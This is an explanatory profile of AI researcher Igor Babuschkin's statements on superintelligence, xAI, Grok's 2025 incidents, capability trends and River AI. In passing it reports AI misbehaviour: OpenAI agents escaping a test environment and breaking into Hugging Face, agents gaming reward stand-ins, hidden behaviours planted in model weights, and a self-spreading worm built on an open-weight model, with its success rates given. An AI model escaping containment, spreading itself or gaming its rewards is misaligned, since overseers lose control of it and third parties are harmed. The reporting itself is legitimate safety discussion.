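# Igor Babuschkin's public views on superintelligence risk and making AI beneficial

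## Who is Igor Babuschkin, and what did he say xAI was for?

Igor Babuschkin is an AI researcher and engineer. He worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, before co-founding xAI with Elon Musk in 2023. He ran much of xAI's engineering until August 2025, when he left to fund work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Since 2026 he has led River AI. Its first product lets developers fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further to change how they behave. Anyone may download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights, of such models. River's longer-term goal is what it calls personal AI, a system that its user owns, controls and keeps training.

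Babuschkin has also spoken in public about superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons and acts better than humans across nearly all intellectual work. His remarks consist of a few long posts, one substantial interview and some short comments, most of them made when he was launching or leaving something. He has given different explanations of why xAI existed.

Babuschkin began as a physicist and worked briefly at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. He was drawn away by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In General Catalyst's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview with the investor Hemant Taneja, he recalled that AlphaGo's results convinced him the most exciting work of the next few years would be in AI. At DeepMind he worked on WaveNet, which generates speech, and AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II partly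 by playing against itself. AlphaStar is an early example of an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal by itself. AlphaStar's training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Babuschkin says he has now worked in that field for ten years. He also contributed to AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes computer programs.

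OpenAI's "scaling philosophy" attracted Babuschkin. This was the bet that language models (programs that learn to predict text) keep improving as they get bigger and train on more data. He helped with large training runs there and has named GPT-3.5 among his projects. He seems to have returned to DeepMind afterwards, since *Fighting 'Woke AI,' Musk Recruits Team to Develop OpenAI Rival* (Victor and Lessin, 2023) described him in February 2023 as having recently left DeepMind.

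### The purpose of xAI in 2023

That February report contains his earliest known account of the project. Babuschkin told Victor and Lessin that the aim was to "improve the reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models, words that *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) quotes from the same interview. This is a modest engineering goal, with no mention of superintelligence. He also said that Musk's objective was not a chatbot with fewer restrictions, which had been the obvious guess because Musk had been complaining that OpenAI trained its chatbot to be "woke".

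By the summer the goal had grown. In its launch statement of 12 July, xAI (2023) said it wanted "to understand the true nature of the universe". The statement was a few short paragraphs long, and its only connection to safety was an adviser it named, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Fortune (2023) noted that most of the twelve men on the company's website had worked at Google or DeepMind.

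Two days later the founders held a live audio event on Twitter. Readwise has a machine transcript, but it leaves most speakers unlabelled after the introductions. In his introduction, Babuschkin said that understanding the universe had always been a passion of his, and that he had teamed up with Musk to "really make a dent in our understanding of the universe" and to advance collective knowledge. DailyAI's *Musk's mission for xAI* also credits the line to him. A later passage is also his, since two other speakers refer back to it by his name. In it he argued that the amount of computing power per person predicts how well a project will go. He concluded that xAI should stay small and give its experts plenty of machines and freedom, and he did not discuss danger in either passage.

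The safety argument at the event came from Musk. He had worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a human at any task) for years, and had hesitated to work on it. By 2023 he thought it would arrive whatever he did, so he could either watch or take part. He said the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He argued that a superintelligence trying to understand the universe would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", because people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together. Shin (2023) reported the argument in the same terms in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*

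Musk preferred relying on an AI's curiosity to giving it explicit moral rules. He said that rules can flip into their opposite. This worry is called the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi, and it does not arise with physics, which has no opposite. He also thought it dangerous to train an AI to say things it does not believe, and cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after its makers order it to hide the mission's purpose. Besides relying on curiosity, he asked for regulators to act as referees, and said that delaying AGI by six or twelve months to make it safe would be no great loss.

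This is a proposal about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue its intended aims, whoever chooses them. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness. It might learn what it could from people and move on, or decide that rough simulations of them would take fewer resources to study.

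Alexander also doubted that anyone could build such an AI. Developers steer a model by rewarding some actions and punishing others, and many different goals fit the same set of rewards. An AI that passed every test of curiosity might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get if the solar system were empty. The owner of an AI that follows orders can at least tell it to stop. The fruit-fly objection is hard to answer, because Musk needs the AI to want people alive and free, and finding people interesting wouldn't by itself make it want either. In a talk that Alexander quotes, Musk himself claimed little for the idea, calling it "the best thing I can come up with" on safety.

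Babuschkin neither made nor disputed this argument in the remarks that are surely his. A summary of the event, which xAI is said to have posted and a reader copied into the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, attributes the argument to Musk alone. Kyle Kosic, another founder and an engineer from OpenAI, said that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities" and that competition was the chief remedy. An unidentified speaker compared AI to rocketry, where engineers cannot build a safe vehicle without knowing how it works, and said that xAI's safety plans would follow the same approach. Safety and the concentration of control, which both matter in Babuschkin's later statements, therefore came up at the launch, but no remark on either can be firmly attributed to him.

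### Two accounts in hindsight

He next told the story in August 2025, in the post announcing his departure and explaining why he was turning to AI safety. He wrote that in early 2023 he had seen a recipe for superintelligence and asked how to ensure people would use it for good. In this account, xAI began as a response to a technology that was coming fast and could go wrong.

The evidence from 2023 partly fits that account. Musk talked about superintelligence and its dangers at the launch, and the company appointed a safety adviser, so the concern predates 2025. But Babuschkin told the press in February 2023, at about the time he says he saw the recipe, that the project would make language models reason better and get facts right. The two statements are compatible. Better reasoning may well have been the missing ingredient he had in mind, and a founder talking to a reporter about a project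 that barely exists has good reason to keep to the engineering. Still, the post is the first place where he publicly describes safe use as part of xAI's purpose, and he wrote it as he left to fund safety work.

A year later, his emphasis had changed again. In the August 2026 interview, Taneja asked what had got him excited about starting xAI. Babuschkin answered that he had liked the idea of "another strong competitor with a different philosophy", one with its own view of which models to build and how they could serve people. He also saw a chance to build reasoning models that could help solve problems in physics, medicine and engineering. He recalled that Musk wanted to know whether such models could help him build a better rocket engine. Reasoning models did not exist yet, "so we made a bet", which paid off. He did not mention safety in this answer, and went straight on to a different problem,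 that a few large companies own and control the technology.

The gap may not mean much. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, edited and condensed the conversation and published it to celebrate River's $1.1 billion funding round. Babuschkin was also answering a question about excitement, so he had little reason to bring up catastrophe. And some of his answer matches the record from 2023. The rocket engine, for instance, appears in the transcript of the launch event, in a complaint that the best AIs of the day produced "nonsense" when people asked them how to design one.

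Nearly everything Babuschkin has said about xAI mentions science, better reasoning and some version of benefit to humanity, but his explanation of why the world needed the company has changed. In 2023 he talked about knowledge, in 2025 about the need to direct a powerful technology towards good ends, and in 2026 about competition. Both later explanations suit what he was doing when he gave them. That doesn't prove he misremembers, but it makes his plain statements from 2023 the better guide to what he was telling people then.

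His departure is weak evidence either way. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had left by February 2026, including Kosic, who went to OpenAI, and Greg Yang, who left for health reasons.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's main product is the chatbot Grok, which Musk advertised as "maximally truth-seeking". Its behaviour in 2025 gives some idea of how the founding purpose fared in practice, and on two occasions Babuschkin answered for it in public.

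Shortly after xAI released Grok 3 that February, users posted screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Then, on 23 February, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. The line instructed Grok to ignore all sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

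Babuschkin replied in several posts that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, and that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". In remarks that eWeek collected, he added that code reviewers had missed it and that "people make mistakes". He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). He said Musk had not been involved "at any point" and xAI had removed the line once people pointed it out. He also defended xAI's practice of leaving its prompts readable, which had exposed the change. In a post embedded by the Latin Times, he wrote that xAI did this because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok, and concluded, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should."

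He had a point about openness, since outsiders caught the change only because they could read the prompt. But by his own account, one employee had altered what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and review had not stopped it. A second incident followed in May, when Grok began raising the subject of "white genocide" in conversations and later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed both on an unauthorised change by an employee. According to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, monitor Grok constantly and prevent staff from editing the prompt without authorisation. If xAI still had to add that last safeguard in May, Babuschkin's verdict in February looks too generous. Platformer's *Great Replacement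 Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compared the two incidents and noted long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants were adjusting Grok's answers for political reasons.

The worst episode came on 8 July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. The company apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced". xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July with an hour-long demonstration. Nobody mentioned the episode during it, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Grok 4 then turned out to look up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said that when a user asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed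 the prompt and published the details.

Critics of the 2023 argument saw this as confirmation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, wrote in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that the truth-seeking plan had misfired for the most basic reason: "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." The episode supports that claim, since xAI had wanted a frank chatbot, had instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, and had got something else. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do with humanity, which was the subject of Musk's argument.

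### The missing safety reports

Grok 4 was a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Developers usually release such models with a system card (or model card), which describes what the model can do, how they tested it for dangers and what they found. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI published no such card for Grok 4 or for earlier versions. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which tests the company had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, noting that even the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek customarily publishes such reports (*Ring The Alarm*, Futurism).

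Marks and Barak both worked for competitors, and Google and OpenAI had each released models before the accompanying cards. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be transparent about its risk assessments. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about a card for Grok 4. Hendrycks, still its adviser, replied on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That answers the charge that nobody had checked, but he gave no results, so outsiders cannot judge the tests.

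xAI published two documents on risk on 20 August 2025, about a week after Babuschkin left. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) lists malicious use and loss of control as the company's two main categories of risk, and commits xAI to evaluating its models and adding safeguards. The other document, a risk management framework (xAI, 2025), covers thresholds and procedures. Some of this work must have begun while Babuschkin was chief engineer, though his part in it is not public.

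AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* singled out the company's test for misalignment, under which xAI would deploy a system if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. The critique also argued that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI had not replied when the piece came out.

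## What did he say about superintelligence when he left xAI?

Babuschkin announced his departure on X on 13 August 2025. Most of the post is a fond account of his career and building xAI, with only a short passage on the dangers of AI. That passage begins with a dinner with Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Tegmark showed him a photo of his two young sons and asked how people could build AI safely so that their children would flourish. Babuschkin wrote that the question moved him deeply.

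Some reporters attributed his exit to the dinner. SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reports that he decided to leave after it, and The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift* makes a similar link in its headline. Babuschkin didn't make that claim himself. He said he was moved, then made an argument about technology that didn't depend on the dinner. Tegmark had been a leading advocate of pausing AI training after GPT-4 came out, but in Babuschkin's account, he asked how to build AI rather than whether to build it.

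As a technical lead on AlphaStar, Babuschkin saw how powerful reinforcement learning becomes when engineers scale it up. He argued that frontier models are now turning into agents that work over longer periods and on a "wider range of tasks", and that their capabilities will keep growing as they do. He said this makes it critical to study and advance AI safety.

### What AlphaStar can and can't support

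In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. They cannot see the whole map, and the benefit of an early decision may not appear until many minutes later. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate moves from recorded human games. It then ran a league in which many versions of the program played one another and learned from winning and losing. Some versions were trained only to find weaknesses in the strongest ones, which then had to learn to fix them. This kept the main versions from becoming good only at beating copies of themselves. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players, five games to nil each. The following year DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a later version placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

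The AlphaStar example supports his claim about power, because nobody wrote its strategies by hand and it got better with more training against stronger opponents. It gives less support to his claim about safety. In StarCraft, DeepMind could reward exactly what it wanted, which was winning. An agent that writes software or manages someone's email has no final score, so its developers have to reward a stand-in for good work, such as passing a set of tests. The agent may learn to satisfy the stand-in in ways nobody wanted, and stronger reinforcement learning makes it better at that too. This problem would have naturally connected AlphaStar to alignment, but Babuschkin went directly from growing capability to the need for research.

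He gave no probability of catastrophe and did not explain how harm would come about, so readers can't tell whether he had in mind criminals using capable agents or systems escaping human control, which call for different research. He did not ask for a pause or for regulation. He also did not criticise xAI, although he had been its chief engineer when it released Grok 4 without a system card.

Babuschkin's farewell post shows only that he believed AI capabilities would grow and that safety research would matter more as a result. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI could accept both claims. The post's omissions don't show that he thought the risks were small, since a farewell post that also launches a fund is an unlikely place to cover what it left out.

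### How his expectations have held up

The part about longer tasks is the easiest to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It uses these times to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as Babuschkin's post, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts its time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

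That doesn't mean GPT-5 could reliably do anything a person does in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

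In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In May, METR had warned that the old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about seven times GPT-5's figure.

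In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Babuschkin's argument depends only on the growth, which is the more certain finding.

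Progress across a "wider range of tasks" has been more uneven. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on work from its own office. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

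The writer Ramez Naam takes the criticism further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index to match METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure those horizons directly, and it warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the number of hours of a real job that AI can do. It doesn't refute Babuschkin's expectation, though, because Naam too finds the capabilities impressive and disputes how far and how fast they have advanced.

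AlphaStar may help explain the unevenness. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, much as a game engine can determine who won. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Babuschkin's example was therefore a better guide to which areas agents would become strong in than to how broad their abilities would be.

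### The Riemann hypothesis

Earlier in the post, while explaining why he had moved from physics to AI, Babuschkin asked whether AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge says he began in an easier area of mathematics and steered towards one where he thought he could combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which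 both work on computer-checked mathematics, endorsed it the next day.

Understanding the proof will take longer. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

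Babuschkin got his answer within about fifteen months. He had asked the question hopefully, as a physicist frustrated with the pace of discovery, not as part of his argument for safety. The proof is still relevant to that argument because it shows how quickly the capabilities he wrote about were growing. It is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone, because an expert guided the work. Alpöge also used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, so public models alone give an incomplete picture of what AI can do.

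### "The singularity is near"

Babuschkin signed off with "The singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer foresee what follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "The Singularity Is Near" as the title of a hopeful book in 2005. Babuschkin gave no date, so it is hard to judge whether he was right about "near".

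The best evidence on it concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic has defined a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic already had, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She based this partly on a METR investigation of Anthropic in which she played no part.

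Outsiders can't check much of that investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's extrapolation is also conditional. The acceleration compounds only if each gain helps produce the next, and models that are poor at designing experiments or picking research directions might slow this process. Babuschkin's description of superintelligence as "near" is easier to defend now than when he wrote it, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it is correct.

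He gave no argument for "bright". If safety research is critical, a good outcome presumably depends on its success, which he gave no reason to expect. By writing "but", he seems to concede that the singularity's approach is cause for worry. The line is best read as hope from someone about to start a new project, not as an estimate of the odds.

### What Babuschkin Ventures promised

The new project was Babuschkin Ventures. In his announcement he promised to support AI safety research and back start-ups building "AI and agentic systems that advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". These are separate promises, since safety research often produces nothing to sell, while a start-up that builds agents may earn a lot. The press blurred the difference. The business news site Verdict, for example, described an investment firm "dedicated to AI safety research", which overstates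 what he had said. Fortune (2026) later called it simply his own venture capital firm.

The two aims can also conflict. Babuschkin wanted to fund safety research because agents were becoming more capable, and he proposed to fund companies that would make more of them. That is consistent if he picked companies that build agents with unusual care, but the announcement included no criteria for choosing them, no budget, and no split between research and investment.

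No safety grant or investment by Babuschkin Ventures appears to be on the public record. A private fund has no duty to publish its grants, so he may have made some quietly. For now, the firm's launch is evidence only of what he intended in August 2025.

### Why did he go?

Casey Newton, the journalist who founded Platformer, read the departure as a sign that xAI did not care about safety. Other evidence supported this view, above all the missing system cards, but the departure adds little to it. A chief engineer might leave to work on safety because his company neglects it, or just as easily because he wants to choose his own projects after two and a half hard years.

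The Decoder was more careful, and suggested from the timing that "internal tensions and ethical concerns may have played a role". It mentioned Grok's political outbursts and a new feature that let users generate nude videos of public figures, but acknowledged that Babuschkin had not linked his exit to any of this. The timing is weak evidence, because xAI had so many scandals in 2025 that almost any departure that year would have closely followed one. Verdict noted that Robert Keele, xAI's head of legal affairs, and Linda Yaccarino, who ran X, had also left recently, but it reported no common cause.

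Babuschkin's account of his departure is warm throughout. He took pride in the Memphis supercomputer, which he said the team assembled in 120 days, and he presented the fund as a continuation of his mission to build AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". Musk replied, "We wouldn't be here without you." Departing founders have good reasons to be gracious, and often a financial stake in the company, so his warmth doesn't rule out a private disagreement. But it is consistent with his behavior earlier in the year, when he answered complaints about Grok by defending xAI's values and openness.

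## What does he now say the danger is?

Babuschkin issued his 2026 warnings as he was starting a new company, River AI. *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it became a Nevada corporation in April. By 11 August it had raised $1.1 billion in funding led by General Catalyst and AMP PBC, with Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Y Combinator and Temasek also investing. River's fine-tuning service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which costs far less than retraining a whole model because it trains only a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium backed by Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company also plans to design its own chip.

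### What is left for people

In the blog post that introduced River, Babuschkin wrote that AI had progressed faster than he expected and would soon be able to do most economically valuable work. He asked what would then be left for people. His wording is close to the definition of AGI used by OpenAI, his former employer, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* gives as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. By that definition, he was predicting AGI soon. He gave no date, and AI could become able to do this work well before employers replace many people with it.

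SiliconANGLE quotes him as writing of personal AI, "It is yours, not rented, and you have real control over it." If he meant this to answer his question about work, it is incomplete, because owning an AI would give people a say over it but wouldn't by itself give them an income. For example, a translator who owns an excellent AI translator gains little if all of her customers own one too.

The evidence on his prediction is mixed across kinds of work, and programming fits it best. Epoch AI and METR tested whether models could rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one such job in 14 hours for $251. The testers think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

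AI agents have done worse at research. In another experiment that Clark describes, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts. The agents handled the engineering, but they settled on a narrow approach early and struggled to abandon one that wasn't working. The sample was very small, and the experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer the best model available. But in Hong's more recent test for Epoch AI, the best public models of November 2026 also fell short of what Epoch expects of its own staff.

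A research office is unrepresentative of the economy, much of which involves physical work. Some progress has been quick in physical work too. In August 2025, people working with Claude took 181 minutes to get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks that the model could not do alone. By May 2026, a newer Claude completed all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes. These tasks still fall far short of laying bricks or caring for a patient.

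So Babuschkin's claim wasn't yet true by late 2026, and the evidence fits a wide range of dates for "soon". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Even the early date applies only to jobs people can do from a computer.

### Control by a few companies

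The August interview focuses most on who controls AI. The interviewer, Taneja, is chief executive of General Catalyst, one of the two firms that had just led River's funding. He agreed warmly with Babuschkin and didn't press him on any of his views.

"It can't be one large company that controls everything," Babuschkin told General Catalyst. He objected to people having to pay for each use of a model that a big laboratory owns and shapes. He also said that businesses that let the laboratories train on their data give away much of what makes them valuable, while the models grow capable enough to take over whole industries.

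He also worried about depending on China, whose companies make many of the best open-weight models. He said the companies might stop releasing these models, and that someone might have embedded hidden behaviours in the weights. The second risk is the closest he came in the interview to describing a danger inside the model itself, though the hidden behaviour would still serve whoever planted it.

He said that nearly everyone today uses the same few leading models, but he could imagine a future split between "very capable, superintelligent AIs that are closed off", available only to governments and large corporations, and a second category of AI for everybody else. He expected open models to dominate the second category because their weights cost nothing.

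He presented this as a forecast about the market and did not say that anyone should prevent it. By his own standards it ought to worry him, because a person in that world might fully control her own AI and still live with decisions that a government or a corporation made with a much better one. Taneja's firm seems comfortable with both categories. Stanciuc reports that when the firm announced the investment, Taneja said America needed to lead in open-weight models "while maintaining a lead in closed frontier models".

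Free weights don't guarantee cheap AI for everyone else, either, because somebody has to pay for the chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in Clark's summary, that a chip able to run the equivalent of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price, which would price out less profitable uses. If Patel is right, users could again be divided into rich and poor even if they all have the same free model. River's chip, which doesn't exist yet, might lower the cost.

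Babuschkin has a commercial interest in this account of the danger, since River sells a way for companies to train and keep their own models. (River also charges by the token, the unit of text AI companies use to measure usage.) That interest doesn't make him wrong, and people do start companies because they believe in the problem, but it may help explain which dangers he chose to discuss. Fear of depending on OpenAI could give a business a reason to buy from River, while fear of superintelligence in general may not.

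### Losing control of the AI itself

In Babuschkin's 2026 account, the danger is that an AI does what its owner wants and the owner is somebody else. Giving people their own AI would address that. He did not mention in the interview that an AI might stop obeying everyone, including its makers. Wider ownership would not help with a system that pursues aims nobody chose, since such a system would be as dangerous with many owners as with one, and perhaps more so.

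People at the leading laboratories were discussing this second danger openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios quotes both him and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That summer, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

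The two dangers can easily exist together. An AI that can do most valuable work could take people's jobs and also support itself by selling its work. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. If only governments and large corporations had access to superintelligence, outsiders would have little chance to notice that its owners were losing control of it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and human extinction together as concerns about superintelligence.

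Their remedies conflict. Once a company releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Clark describes a prototype computer worm, built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects and uses it to plan the next attack. Because the worm doesn't rely on a company's service, no company can shut it off. It found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases and then copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, so it succeeded roughly 37% of the time overall. The researchers had, however, designed it to spread and supplied some of its tools.

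Supporters of open weights have a reasonable reply. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 270 companies and organisations accept that modified models are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is a good argument about hackers, but it is less convincing about superintelligence, where a single failure might leave defenders no time to learn from it.

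### Are open models catching up?

Babuschkin's case for River rests partly on his forecast for open models. He told General Catalyst that they were closing the gap with proprietary models, would probably get "very close this year", and might one day surpass them. He thought that most AI use would run on open models within four or five years, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

In early 2026, open models were close behind closed ones, but the figures didn't show that they were about to catch up. From January, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. The gap was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, had been doubling about every four months. If open models follow the same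 curve, a four-month lag means they can complete tasks only half as long as those closed models can.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The private figure is probably the better guide to how well a model will handle a company's own problems. The analysis also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so open models have not been catching up steadily. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical lag at 6 to 18 months and stresses that it has been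 stable.

These comparisons use only publicly available models, and laboratories also have stronger ones they haven't released. In September 2026, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than the company's new GPT-6 Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Babuschkin's forecast therefore holds up fairly well if "very close" means a few months behind the models laboratories sell. The gap is wider when unreleased models are included, so in a sense the split he imagined has already begun.

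His two forecasts are also harder to combine than he let on. If open models catch up with the best closed ones, no separate class of superintelligence stays out of reach. Both forecasts could come true, one after the other, if the laboratories stopped selling their best models. Open developers sometimes improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and they would lose that source. Distillation is already disputed. The open-weights letter defends it as a normal technique, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a crackdown on its industrial-scale use, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

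### Slowing down

Babuschkin does not seem to have said publicly whether he wants AI development to slow down. He had a prominent chance to do so on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. The signatories warned that automated AI research might push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing progress across the whole frontier. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

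Neither Babuschkin nor River appears in the list of 1,134 signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list gives employers even for the 267 anonymous signatories. It doesn't include people who signed later, and Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. People at small companies could sign, since the chief executive of Inherent, another start-up, did.

Babuschkin's absence from the letter on slowing down is very little evidence that he opposes slowing down, because his company, River, was also missing from the open-weights letter, which he agrees with. The signatories of the open-weights letter opposed premature restrictions on open models and wanted customers to own the value they create with AI, which is almost exactly his position. General Catalyst, AMP, Nvidia, AMD and Y Combinator all signed it, but River was not on Microsoft's list of signatories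 as of 3 August.

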